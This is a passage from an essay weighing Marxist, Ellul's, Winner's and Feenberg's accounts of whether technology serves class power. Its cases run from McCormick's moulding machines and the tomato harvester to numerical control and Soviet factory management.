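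Here Marx does what Marxists accuse Ellul of doing, and writes about a relation between people as if it were a person. He is partly mocking when he says that value has an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs. He goes on to argue that the increase comes from workers who produce more than they receive in wages, so money does not grow without human beings. Growth is "automatic" in the sense that nobody has to choose it as the aim, because anyone who invests money to get more of it has already accepted that aim.

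This is more than a remark about motives, because Marx thinks owners cannot simply run their mills as they think best. He treats competition as a law that confronts every capitalist from outside, including those who dislike the result. In one of his examples, twenty-six firms in the Staffordshire potteries, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, asked in 1863 for legislation to limit children's working hours. They said that competition made it impossible for them to do so voluntarily. Each firm controlled its own kilns and workers, but none could afford to send the children home early unless the others did the same.

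Feenberg concludes that Marx did not need to assume that capitalists were greedy or cruel. They were under pressure from the market and from their workers' resistance, and anyone who ignored these pressures went out of business. This also explains how Marx could call the capitalist both a master and a personification of capital. The capitalist had great power over the people in his factory, but hardly any over whether the factory had to keep growing and cutting its costs.

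The potteries also show that the compulsion has limits. Parliament extended the factory laws to them in 1864, and because the rule bound every firm, it freed each one to do what it could not do alone. But Marx noted that when the law shortened the working day in the textile mills, owners ran the machines faster and got more work out of each hour. Industry grew more quickly under the ten-hour day than it had under the twelve-hour day. He expected the strain to eventually force another cut in hours. In his account, people can steer the process from outside, through the state, but they have to keep steering because it keeps pushing in the same direction.

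### Postone's treadmill

The historian Moishe Postone, who taught at the University of Chicago, made this side of Marx the centre of his book *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that the basic problem with capitalism is the role that work plays in it. Most Marxists, he thought, had wrongly blamed markets and private property, which let capitalists take what workers made, and had seen nothing wrong with the factory itself. In a capitalist society, people obtain one another's products by working, whatever the work is, so labour ties them together in place of custom or open command. This puts everyone under a pressure that no particular person exerts. Postone took Marx's phrase "automatic subject" seriously, and concluded that in Marx's mature theory capital, not the working class, is the subject of history.

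He explains the pressure with an example from weaving. Suppose a weaver normally produces 20 yards of cloth an hour, and the power loom raises this to 40. Its first owners gain for a time. Once everybody has a power loom, 40 yards becomes the normal output, and an hour of weaving is worth the same as before. A weaver who still makes 20 yards now earns half as much for the hour. Postone calls this a treadmill, because producers who raise their productivity have to keep raising it.

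Many economists reject the idea that labour determines value, but the example does not depend on it, since competition would lower the price of cloth anyway. The example leaves out that there is now twice as much cloth, so the treadmill did benefit people who had been short of shirts.

Postone's answer draws on the *Grundrisse*, where Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because it constantly reduces the labour needed to make things yet continues to measure wealth by labour. Marx imagined a time when workers would merely supervise production, wealth would depend on science and society's general knowledge, and people could use the hours saved for their own development. Production for exchange would then break down. More than 150 years later it has not, and Postone does not predict that it will. He thinks machinery makes much work unnecessary while capital keeps people dependent on doing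 it, so the shorter working life Marx described remains possible but will not come about by itself.

Postone's theory is also more pessimistic than most Marxism about what a change of owners would achieve. If capital has shaped industrial work itself, planners who take over the factories and keep the same kind of work will also keep the compulsion. This view is closer to Ellul's than many Marxists would like. Some of them object that Postone leaves too little room for class. They have a point, because a mill-owner who tires of the treadmill can sell the mill and live on the money, while a weaver has only labour to sell.

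Still, on this reading, Marx and Ellul agree that a few powerful people do not simply decide how technology will develop. They disagree about what drives its development. For Ellul, it is the more efficient method, which people adopt because they have come to value efficiency above everything else. For Marx, it is the need to sell at a profit, and a better method that is not profitable exerts no pressure. In *Capital*, he mentions that the English did not use a stone-breaking machine invented by Americans because they paid stone-breakers so little that the machine would have cost more. He adds that in some places in England women still hauled canal boats because they were cheaper than horses.

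## What evidence is there that technology serves class power?

English canal owners hired women to haul boats because horses cost more, so the owners' costs decided which method was used. The class-power thesis generalises from cases like this. Its weak form holds that owners decide which machines to buy and how people will work with them. The strong form adds that owners' interests shape the design of the machines.

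*The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986) suggests why the strong form sounds odd to most people. We tend to divide technology into making, which we leave to engineers, and using, which we imagine as picking up a tool and putting it down. This division leaves out the question of whether a design settles something before anyone uses it.

Both forms conflict with Ellul's automatism, the idea that the most efficient method selects itself. Owners would gain from an efficient machine too, so showing that they gained from a machine isn't enough. Better evidence would be a case in which owners chose a less efficient method, or picked whichever of two workable methods gave them more control.

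### McCormick's moulding machines

In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, whose Chicago factory made reapers, was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, whose skilled members shaped the sand moulds for casting iron. He added largely untested pneumatic moulding machines to the foundry, at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne, who quotes McCormick as wanting to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the moulders who had organised the union. Unskilled workers could run the machines, but the castings were worse and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time it had destroyed the union.

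An engineer comparing the quality and cost of castings would have kept the moulders. An economist might reply that McCormick was thinking long term, since a factory without a union could pay lower wages for years. That may be right, but it does little to support Ellul's argument. If an owner saves money because his workers can no longer bargain, he has moved income from them to himself without getting more out of the factory's iron, coal and labour.

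The case supports the weak form better than the strong one. McCormick bought the machines as a weapon, but nothing in Winner's account suggests that their inventors designed them as one. The company eventually got rid of them, so cost mattered too. Better moulding machines spread through American foundries in the early twentieth century, so a follower of Ellul could say that McCormick had bought too early.

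Winner's most famous example of politics in a design is the roughly two hundred low overpasses that Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building for decades, put across the parkways of Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for the twelve-foot buses. According to Moses's biographer Robert Caro, he wanted to keep poor and black people, who usually travelled by bus, away from places such as Jones Beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the parkways' rules already barred buses, and that buses could reach the beach by other roads. If so, Moses may well have had the prejudice Caro describes, but the bridges added little to the existing ban on buses.

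### The tomato harvester

Starting in the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests a row of tomatoes in a single pass. It cuts the plants, shakes the fruit loose and loads it into containers that hold up to 25 tons. Before the machine, farmworkers went through each field three or four times, picking only the ripe tomatoes. The machine handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders produced tougher varieties, which Winner says were less tasty.

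Studies in California found that the tomato harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000. If the savings figure does not already account for that price, a grower had to harvest at least 7,000 tons to recover it, which ruled out small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

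Unlike McCormick's machines, the harvester was efficient by the usual measure, which left out what farmworkers and small growers lost. Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler, the economists Winner cites for the savings, calculated that the gains were large enough to make up the displaced workers' lost wages and still leave a good return, but nobody compensated the workers. A machine can therefore be efficient for a society as a whole and still make some of its poorest members worse off, depending on who has the power to insist on a share of the gains.

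The timing of the harvester's adoption also matters. Until the end of 1964, growers could hire Mexican labourers through the bracero programme, a government scheme for temporary farm work, and very few used the harvester. When the scheme ended, they switched to the machine within a few years. The economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel later found that ending the programme across the United States did not raise farm wages, although its opponents had hoped it would, and that growers had turned to machines where they could. The tomato growers had a machine ready because a public university had spent years developing it, while the workers had no comparable alternative.

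Yet nobody seems to have plotted this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the harvester's developers had no wish to concentrate the industry in fewer hands. Winner argues that no plot was needed, because agricultural research at American public universities had favoured large farming businesses for decades. He compares this to a stacked deck, from which some people were bound to get better cards. The pattern of research funding partly explains why the losses fell on the farmworkers and small growers. The same events could also be described as drift, since nobody chose the overall result, but drift does not explain why those groups were the ones who lost.

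California Rural Legal Assistance, which represented farmworkers, sued the university for spending tax money on research that benefited a few private interests. The university replied that accepting this argument would mean giving up all research with any practical use. A trial judge partly sided with the farmworkers in 1987, but an appeal court reversed the decision. The university treated research as something to accept or refuse whole, though it could have studied equipment for small farms without giving up practical research. Winner points out that people also choose a machine's features after deciding to build it. For instance, electronic sorters were later added to the harvester, which changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming.

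### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, compared two designs for the same job. A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts a piece of metal to a precise shape. The machinist controlled its speed and movements, and so had a good deal of say over how much got made. Machinists often held back their output, because if they worked too fast the company might cut the rate it paid for each piece. Noble retells a story from a sociologist who took a job in a machine shop in the 1940s, where a superintendent demanded 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock and the men standing nearby laughed aloud.

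In 1946 and 1947 General Electric and a few smaller firms developed a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and playing back the tape made more parts like it, so the work still depended on the machinist's skill. The rival system, numerical control, began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. In 1949 he persuaded the US Air Force to pay for its development, and he subcontracted most of the research to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which demonstrated a working machine in 1952. Programmers in an office could turn an engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the cutter's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, without the machinist.

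Noble interviewed engineers who had worked on both systems at General Electric. The company had begun its project soon after the largest strike in its history, led by machinists, and had kept the work secret. At demonstrations of record-playback, potential customers saw the drawback at once, and one asked for a machine that "will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer explained that with record-playback the machinist kept control of speeds and output. Numerical control gave that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have it?" Noble does not think managers wanted control only as a means to profit. He remarks that a machine that weakens workers' resistance looks the same on a balance sheet as a gun in the hands of a company's strike-breakers.

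He acknowledges the technical reasons for the choice. The Air Force wanted wing sections and other complicated parts that needed a cutter to move along four or five axes at once, and record-playback could not make them. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and clamps that guide ordinary machining. The choice was less obvious for simpler parts, since record-playback was just as accurate and needed no computer or programmers, which would have suited small workshops.

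Small workshops never got the chance to buy numerically controlled machine tools. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Before it started buying the machines, only one toolmaker had invested its own money in them. In 1955, when the only complete machine was in the MIT laboratory, the Air Force undertook to buy and maintain more than a hundred for its contractors. It also promoted a standard programming language, APT, which was flexible but required large computers and highly trained staff. Firms that could not afford APT lost the chance of military contracts. According to Noble, APT's dominance held back simpler languages for a decade.

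A customer with unusual needs and a great deal of public money created the market for numerical control, so the technology was not adopted simply because it was efficient. Noble also reports that firms rarely checked whether the machines had paid for themselves, and that some went bankrupt after believing the salesmen. But record-playback never had a proper commercial trial, so nobody can say that it would have been cheaper. It also had a disadvantage, since a machinist had to cut a new part whenever the design changed, while with numerical control a programmer could alter the instructions.

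Noble's account of the motives goes further than his evidence. He interprets engineers' distrust of human error as capital's distrust of labour. The remarks from General Electric support this interpretation for the managers there. But the MIT engineers knew little about cutting metal and liked the mathematics, and the Air Force wanted production that it could quickly move between factories in a war. All of them had reason to prefer the same machine, so it is hard to tell how much the wish to control machinists contributed.

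Noble thinks design leaves some things undecided. In a Connecticut factory he asked two managers why the operators couldn't write their own programs. They said the operators would never understand the programming language. Noble replied that operators often read the coded tapes to find out what the machine would do next. One manager finally admitted that they did not want the operators to write programs. The obstacle was a decision about how to use the machine, which fits the weak form.

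By the time Noble expanded his study into the book *Forces of Production* (1984), the technology had changed. In the 1970s manufacturers began fitting small computers to the machines, so operators could write or correct programs on the shop floor. When Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared factories in Britain and West Germany, they found that German firms, which had many workers with craft apprenticeships, more often let those workers do the programming. A 1968 survey that Noble cites had found that British machinists kept their pay and their control of the whole job only where the older, simpler systems were in use. So design did matter in the 1960s, but numerical control was less closely tied to office control than it had seemed.

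### Braverman on deskilling

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that machinists' experience was typical of work under capitalism. An employer buys workers' time but still has to get the work out of them. Craftsmen who know more about the job than the employer can set their own pace, so managers collect that knowledge, plan the work in an office and leave workers to carry out instructions. Machinery helps managers do this because engineers can build the instructions into it.

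Dividing a job also saves wages, a point Braverman took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them need a craftsman who earns $6 an hour, and anyone could do the rest for $2 an hour. The job costs $60 if the craftsman does all of it and $28 if the employer divides it, although it still takes ten hours. An economist would call this efficient because it frees a skilled person for skilled work, but the craftsman may disagree if there isn't enough skilled work to fill his week.

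According to Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology*, Braverman and his followers argued that unskilled jobs exist because employers with uncommitted workers redesigned the work to control it from above. This reversed the usual explanation, which attributes such jobs to the advance of technology or to differences in intelligence. Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis made a related argument that American schools had adapted to supply workers for each level of the hierarchy.

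Later research supports Braverman on some crafts but not on work in general. The economic historians Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo found that in nineteenth-century American manufacturing the share of craft workers fell and the share of machine operatives and labourers rose, as Braverman would have expected, but the share of white-collar workers rose too. In the whole economy, the share of low-skilled jobs fell between 1850 and the early twentieth century, and the share of highly skilled jobs rose. The British economist Andrew Friedman argued that managers often gave more discretion to skilled workers who were hard to replace, to keep their loyalty. Employers want profit and reliable work, and deskilling is only one way to get them.

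### Captives of whom?

Noble's history largely supports Melman's remark that men are captives only of other men, because we can name the people who decided, or at least their offices. But many of them were Air Force officials, professors and salaried engineers rather than capitalists. Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* similarly describes the "masters of technical systems" as corporate and military leaders and professional bodies such as those of physicians and engineers. He thinks these groups have more influence over towns, housing and work than all the institutions of government combined. If he is right, the people in charge form a wider group than the owning class, and the evidence that this group holds power is stronger than the evidence that owners hold all of that power.

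The harvester fits Melman's argument less well. We can identify the breeders, engineers, growers and university officials who contributed to it, but none seems to have wanted to hold the farmworkers captive.

Marcuse's theory fits such cases better because it does not require a master controlling the machinery. A member of the Frankfurt School of German Marxist thinkers, he argued in the 1960s that domination is part of technical reason itself, before anyone applies it to a particular purpose. In a time-and-motion study, for example, the engineer with the stopwatch may have nothing against the workers, but he arranges their movements for the greatest output and does not measure whether they find the work interesting. His calculations can be honest and still produce a factory that suits the owner. Marcuse also thought this domination was hard to resist because, in a passage that Winner quotes,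 it had become "productive, and even beneficial". He argued that automation could have given people mostly free time, but they remained tied to their jobs and on the whole accepted it.

Marcuse's claim that all technical calculation contains domination helps to explain why efficiency and class power so often seem to coincide. But it is nearly as broad as Ellul's claim, and if it is true, it is hard to say what difference the ruling class makes. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the Frankfurt School, objected that controlling nature through work is a project of the whole human species, and that Marcuse could not describe the different science he seemed to want. Feenberg, who studied under Marcuse, partly agrees, saying that none of these thinkers came close to giving a concrete idea of the new technology they called for.

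### Feenberg's third position

Feenberg contrasts the instrumental view with substantive theories such as Ellul's and Heidegger's, in which technology is a cultural force that reshapes whatever it touches. His example is fast food. Someone with an instrumental view sees a good hamburger as a meal without the bother of cooking, while someone with a substantive view notices that the family no longer sits down together in the evening. Feenberg thinks the second observer sees more, but that both have a "take it or leave it" attitude, because they argue about how much technology to accept without asking whether it could be different.

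Andrew Feenberg argues in his critical theory of technology that social values shape the design of technical systems as well as their use, and that people can contest the design. Once a value has become a standard or procedure, which he calls a technical code, engineers follow it without thinking of it as political. His example is the choice between an assembly line and work teams, which can both make a car but require different kinds of worker.

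In later work, Feenberg uses *operational autonomy* to mean managers' freedom to choose equipment and organise work as long as the firm meets its financial targets. Managers use this freedom to keep their position, as the coordinators do in Marx's chapters on cooperation. The idea explains the General Electric managers rather well without requiring them to be malicious.

If people can contest designs, there should be cases where they succeeded. Winner gives one, although it is not about class. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings and pavements kept many of them out of public life. Nobody had intended this; designers had not thought about disabled people. Under pressure from the movement, and later from the law, builders and manufacturers began to change their designs. These changes were fairly cheap, however, and did not threaten anyone's authority. Noble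 describes a case that did affect authority, in which a company let a group of machine-tool workers do without foremen and punch clocks, schedule their own work and learn some programming. Absenteeism fell, and less metal was scrapped. The company ended the experiment after a few years, and complained that the union wanted to extend it to other parts of the business.

Feenberg hopes that better designs can allow democratic control without reducing efficiency, so that nobody has to give up prosperity to participate. Noble's example of the workers suggests that this is sometimes possible, but it also shows that managers may refuse it even when it works.

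### When motives stop mattering

Winner objects to critics who look no further than the power holders behind an invention, because people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. Once they have invested money in it and arranged their habits around it, the original choice is hard to undo. Moses died in 1981, and his bridges still stand. Banning the tomato harvester in 1980 would not have brought back some 3,400 growers, because others had taken over the business and plant breeders had changed the tomato.

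Winner adds that some technologies offer little choice of design even at the start. An atom bomb requires a strict chain of command under any government. If power stations ran on plutonium, which thieves could use to make a bomb, he expects the police would demand wiretaps and background checks, and the public would find it hard to refuse. With most technologies the requirement is less certain. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed large hierarchies of managers because small family firms could not run them safely. Winner replies that this shows hierarchy suits railways, but not whether they could run without it.

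Winner is right that exposing McCormick's or Moses's motives does not remove what they built. He is less convincing if he means that owners' interests matter less once a system is running, because equipment wears out and someone has to choose its replacement. McCormick scrapped his moulding machines after three years. Factories replaced their tape-controlled machine tools with computerised ones within a generation, and each replacement let the people in charge decide again who would write the programs.

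## Does a change of ruling class change the technology?

If the people in charge have a fresh choice with each new machine, a revolution that replaces them should show how much depends on who is in charge. Russia after 1917 is the obvious case. If the autonomy thesis is right, the new rulers should end up with the same machines, managers and discipline as the old ones, whatever they intended. On the weak form of the class-power thesis, workers in power would keep most of the machines but change the hours, the pace and who gives the orders. On the strong form, they would also build different machines over the years.

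The Soviet case appears to support Ellul, whose claim that capitalist and communist societies converge rests largely on it. Soviet factories had bosses, quotas and piece rates, and many had American equipment. But the Soviet Union is a fair test only if the working class came to power there, and many Marxists deny that it did.

### What Lenin expected

Winner separates the ordinary goals of any industrial state from the distinctive goals of revolutionary socialists in a part of *Autonomous Technology* called "The Revolution and Its Tools". The ordinary goals are jobs, growth, a rising standard of living and strong armed forces, and he calls a state that pursues them a "technological maintenance state". Revolutionary socialists also wanted to abolish classes, let workers run the economy and the government, and eventually do away with the division of labour. Winner asks whether large-scale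 technology, which plainly serves the ordinary goals, can also serve the distinctive ones.

Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, was sure that a change of ruling class could change the technology. In *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote shortly before the Bolsheviks took power in October 1917, workers elect their officials, dismiss them at will, pay everyone equally and take turns at supervision. Lenin thought that armed workers could replace the capitalists in the control of production within twenty-four hours. He dealt with the engineers in a parenthesis, saying that they obeyed the capitalists today and would "work even better tomorrow obeying the armed workers". Winner saw a danger that experts whom nobody could replace might demand privileges and become a new class, and another that workers might prefer methods less productive than the experts'.

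Lenin also argued that the division of labour would disappear. He thought capitalism had already simplified accounting and control so much that anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take a turn at them. He expected an enormous growth in production after the revolution to remove the remaining difference between mental and physical work. This is partly why he cared so much about electricity. In 1920 he told a meeting of young Communists that they could build a communist society only after electrifying the whole country.

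Winner thinks the opposite happened. As technical systems grew larger and more complicated, specialised jobs multiplied and the gap between planning work and doing it widened. He grants that some supposedly expert posts need little expertise, but his answer to whether a society can have the productivity of modern systems without hierarchy is "a firm 'no'". He gives no figures, but he must be right about specialisation, since an electricity grid needs far more kinds of expert than a steam-driven mill. Specialisation is different from hierarchy, though. A surgeon and an anaesthetist do very different jobs, and neither has to be the other's boss. The growing number of occupations counts against Marx's hope that people would move freely from one kind of work to another, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could elect their managers.

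### Taylorism in a workers' state

In April 1918, now responsible for running factories, Lenin published *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, which recommends the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who used stopwatch studies to prescribe the quickest way of doing each job. In the title of a 1914 article, Lenin had called this system man's enslavement by the machine, although even then he expected workers' committees to make good use of it one day. He now called it a mixture of "refined brutality" and great scientific achievement, and said that the Soviet Republic had to adopt whatever was valuable in it. He also wanted to try piece-work, in which workers earn according to how much they produce.

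Within six months of the revolution, Winner's worry about the experts had come true, at least as far as pay was concerned. The engineers had not simply obeyed the armed workers, and Lenin proposed to hire a thousand leading experts, some of them foreign, at 25,000 roubles a year each. He estimated that bonuses might bring the total to 100 million. He openly called this a step backward from the Paris Commune, the revolutionary city government of 1871, which had limited officials' salaries to workmen's wages. He expected the high salaries to corrupt both officials and workers, and hoped that better organisation would soon make such pay unnecessary.

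Lenin then defended a new decree that gave individual railway executives dictatorial powers. He argued that large-scale machine industry requires strict unity of will, achieved "by thousands subordinating their will to the will of one." This would feel like following the conductor of an orchestra if the workers were disciplined enough, but otherwise it might take the form of a dictatorship. Workers could argue about their conditions in public meetings, but at work they had to obey the Soviet leader without question. Lenin also wanted voters to be able to recall their representatives, and said that the firmer the government became, the more kinds of control from below it would need.

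### Engels and the authority of steam

Lenin's argument had a precedent in Engels, whose 1872 article *On Authority* opposed anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. Engels asks readers to suppose that the workers already own the land and the factories. In their cotton mill, the cotton still goes through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everyone has to start and finish at hours that depend on the steam engine. The workers can agree on those hours among themselves. They can settle other questions through a delegate or, if possible, by majority vote, but then everyone must comply. A railway likewise needs a "dominant will", which may be a committee's, and on a ship in danger everybody must instantly obey one person. Engels concludes that the machinery of a big factory is much more despotic than small capitalists have ever been, and that people who harness nature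 submit to "a veritable despotism independent of all social organisation".

Engels's claim is a problem for the class-power thesis. If the despotism of the mill comes from the steam engine rather than from the class that owns it, workers who take over the mill will gain the profits but remain under the same discipline. Engels, a socialist and Marx's closest collaborator, agrees with Ellul here. In *Read On Authority*, an anarchist reply, judgesabo objects that socialism was supposed to stop workers from being appendages of the machine. Winner points to a conflict with *Capital*, where Marx says that modern industry removes the technical need to tie each worker to one task for life, but that capitalist ownership then brings the practice back.

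Engels proves less than his tone suggests, however. He defines authority as imposing another person's will on ours, so spinners who outvote a colleague about the starting time exercise authority over him just as the mill-owner did. The mill example supports Marx's remark that large-scale work needs common regulation, but it doesn't show that a boss has to make the rules. Of Engels's examples, only the ship requires obedience to one person, and he limits this to moments of danger. Feenberg (2002), in *Transforming Technology*, accordingly reads the article as a gesture towards workplace democracy, which Engels favoured within practical limits but not as a matter of principle.

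Winner asks whether railways require hierarchy or merely suit it, and the same question applies here. His 1980 essay also separates conditions inside a workplace from conditions in society at large, and Engels claims a requirement only inside the workplace. Even there, Engels's example depended on a particular source of power. A single steam engine drove all the machines in a mill through shafts and belts, so everybody had to work while it ran. In the twentieth century, factories gave machines their own electric motors, so managers could run one room while another stood idle. Most factories still kept fixed hours, so the reason must have been something other than steam, either the need to coordinate the rooms or the employers' wishes.

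Lenin had quoted Engels with approval in *The State and Revolution*. In 1918 he kept Engels's argument about discipline but dropped the delegates and majority votes during working hours.

### What happened in the factories

Workers gained some control in 1917, when they elected committees in many factories. The historian S. A. Smith, who studied the Petrograd committees, found that they mostly stepped in to keep plants open when the owners threatened to close them. The committees also wanted a central body to coordinate production, so they were less parochial than the Bolsheviks later claimed. The new government legalised workers' control in November 1917, but early the next year it put the committees under the trade unions. By late 1920, individual managers ran 1,783 of the 2,051 important enterprises for which the historian E. H. Carr gives figures.

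Piece rates spread too, and in the 1930s they covered most industrial work. In August 1935 the coal miner Alexei Stakhanov cut 102 tons in one shift, about fourteen times his quota, with helpers who propped up the roof behind him. The Soviet government celebrated him as a model worker. In 1936 it raised output quotas across industry, so many workers had to produce more to earn the same pay. The American machinists in Noble's account held back output because they feared this.

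Soviet planners also bought whole factories from abroad. The steelworks at Magnitogorsk was modeled on US Steel's plant at Gary, Indiana, and a Cleveland firm drew up its first designs. Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had built factories for Henry Ford, designed the tractor plant at Stalingrad. Ellul would say that such plants need a hierarchy wherever they stand, and Noble would say that their American designers had built the hierarchy in, so imported equipment can't show which of them is right.

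The same kind of equipment did not always produce the same kind of factory, though. Donald Filtzer, a historian of Soviet labour, found that workers in the 1930s had lost the power to act together but kept considerable individual power because labour was scarce. They changed jobs, arrived late and worked slowly, and managers who had a plan to fulfil often put up with it. An American foreman in 1935 could replace a slow worker with someone waiting outside the gate for a job. Public ownership had changed life on the shop floor, but not in the way socialists had hoped.

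This matters for Winner's claim that rulers of any class end up taking much the same steps, because he also expects what their societies produce to be "about the same". He judged the Soviet Union a remarkable success as a technological maintenance state and a miserable failure by the goals of the revolution. He was right about the failure, but the success looks doubtful now, since growth was already slowing when he wrote in 1977 and the state collapsed in 1991. Soviet industry made plenty of steel and tanks but never enough decent shoes, and its managers hoarded workers instead of dismissing them. So rulers with similar machines had produced a different range of goods and a different labour market.

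### War, rivalry and a new ruling class

Marxists usually begin their defence by pointing to the wartime emergency. Trotsky, the commander of the Red Army, pointed out in 1920 that the Donets region had supplied 94 per cent of industry's coal and 74 per cent of its ore, and that the Urals had supplied much of the rest. The civil war cut off both regions, and foreign armies and their Russian allies held the oilfields. A present-day Marxist guide, *Lenin in a year*, similarly presents one-man management as a response to problems such as the shattered railways, and stresses that the soviets (elected councils) would appoint the managers.

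Desperate conditions help to explain why Lenin acted when he did. But he also argued that large-scale machine industry by its nature needs a single will, an argument that would apply equally in peacetime. The Communist leadership insisted on one-man management again in 1929, years after the civil war ended.

By then the better explanation was rivalry with other states. In February 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that their country was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced ones, and that it had ten years to catch up or be crushed. Germany invaded in June 1941. A government in that position will take the quickest route to steel and tanks, which was to copy factories that already worked. The pressure came from armed rivals, as it did when Japan returned to firearms. This is a good answer to Ellul because it gives a cause for the likeness other than technique. It also weakens any version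 of the class-power thesis that looks only at classes inside one country.

Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, made the rivalry part of a Marxist theory in 1948. He argued that the Soviet Union had become state capitalist because its government behaved like one enormous firm, its officials together acted as the capitalist, and the arms race forced them to keep investing, much as competition forces a mill-owner to. On this account, Russia had replaced one capitalist ruling class with another, which would explain why the factories stayed much the same. Other Marxists disagreed. Trotsky had held until his death in 1940 that the officials were a privileged group but not a class, because they didn't own the factories and couldn't leave them to their children. Winner notes that Ellul also considered "state capitalism" the most accurate label for mid-century governments in general, though Ellul blamed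 the state's own techniques for it.

Cliff's reply risks being circular. If a Marxist infers from the bosses and quotas that a new class must have taken power, then no factory could count as evidence against the class-power thesis. The reply needs evidence of who ruled that doesn't come from how work was organised. Plenty of such evidence shows that, by any ordinary test, Soviet workers were not the ruling class. They could not choose their government, form independent unions or decide how much of their output went into investment. When workers in Novocherkassk struck over food prices and wages in 1962, soldiers shot more than twenty of them.

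But this leaves open why they lost power so quickly. If complicated plants need experts, and the experts and administrators then become a class, technology has helped create the new rulers, and the Marxist reply concedes much of Winner's case. Individual managers began to return in 1918, when workers were still using equipment from before the revolution, so the imported plants cannot have been the cause. The inherited plants may have been a cause, but in the same months workers were also leaving hungry cities for their villages, and the Bolsheviks were closing rival parties.

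### Redesigning what the capitalists left

Feenberg, like Postone, partly blames the Marxist habit of faulting capitalist ownership while trusting the factory itself. The leading German Marxist, Karl Kautsky, promised workers shorter hours under socialism but no great change in the work. So when early attempts at workers' control made Russian factories less efficient, the Bolsheviks blamed workers' control without asking whether they could reorganise the factories to suit it. Feenberg thinks Marx contributed to this mistake by not distinguishing between owning a factory and controlling the work inside it. Under capitalism the same people usually did both, so Marx could suppose that abolishing private property would end their control as well as their ownership.

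Feenberg concludes that anyone who runs industry from above ends up "in precisely the position of the capitalist", because the workers still have no stake in the result and someone has to make them work. The existing machinery and division of labour already solve that problem, so the new managers adopt them. In the introduction to an earlier version of the book, Feenberg adds that a government must be very strong to keep out the world market while it builds a new culture, and that it can become that strong only by using capitalism's authoritarian methods. This explanation resembles Winner's in that the position constrains whoever occupies it, but unlike Winner, Feenberg thinks workers could abolish the position.

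Feenberg's alternative relies on an idea he calls the ambivalence of technology. A revolution has to start with the machines it inherits, but it can use them to build a second generation that suits different purposes. Suppose workers take over a machine-tool factory whose programmers sit in an office. In the first year they keep the machines and elect the manager. Then they train operators to write programs, and when the equipment wears out they order replacements that operators can program on the shop floor. Production doesn't have to stop, and after fifteen years or so the factory no longer depends on the old hierarchy. Feenberg wants this to be the main business of a transition to socialism from its first day, whereas Marx and Lenin put off changing the division of labour until a distant later phase.

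Feenberg also suggests signs of such a transition, including elected management, education that goes well beyond the economy's immediate needs, and professional training that takes account of a wider range of human needs. Taken one at a time, these measures may look wasteful by capitalist standards, and they make sense only as parts of a larger change. The Soviet Union had public ownership and planning but little democracy and no new direction in technology, so on Feenberg's view it never tested the idea. The argument is persuasive, but a measure that looks wasteful may simply be wasteful, and its supporters could say for decades that the benefits will arrive with the rest of the change.

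He makes a similar complaint about his opponents, the theorists of convergence. When a socialist policy helps the economy grow, they say it happened to fit the needs of technology at that stage. When it slows growth, they call it ideology and predict its failure. On this reasoning, politics can never count as a cause of development.

Workers have occasionally described the sort of technology Feenberg has in mind. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that was cutting jobs, published a plan for about 150 products that its factories could make instead of weapons, including heat pumps and kidney machines. They also proposed remote-handling devices that would follow the movements of a skilled operator, much as record-playback had done. The company rejected the plan, so it doesn't establish whether the products would have been profitable.

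### How much can one revolution settle?

Winner lists several other causes of the Soviet outcome, including the leaders' personalities, factional conflict, war and economic crisis, and says it would be absurd to credit technology alone. He is right, and we can't test how the revolution would have gone without the civil war. The Soviet case is still enough to refute Marxists who thought state ownership would by itself free workers from managers. It leaves open whether another change of rulers could alter factory work, because the people with the most reason to alter it soon lost the chance to try.

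Evidence from other countries helps a little. Chinese Communists copied Soviet one-man management in the early 1950s and then turned against it. Under rules that Mao Zedong endorsed in 1960, officials did manual work, workers took part in management, and teams of workers, technicians and officials tackled technical problems together. In 1977 Winner found the evidence of success inconclusive. Deng Xiaoping's government restored factory directors' authority in the 1980s. Feenberg expects most countries that leave the usual path to return to it once they have measured the cost. But Communist Party committees supervised the Chinese experiment, so it has the same main defect as the Soviet one.

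Yugoslavia came closer to a real test. From 1950 the law gave elected workers' councils authority over their firms, which used ordinary industrial equipment. Sociologists who sat in on the meetings found that managers and specialists did most of the talking and usually got their way. This supports Winner's worry about experts, since the workers had a vote but not the knowledge to use it fully. The case does not test Feenberg's proposal, because the Yugoslavs kept the division of labour.

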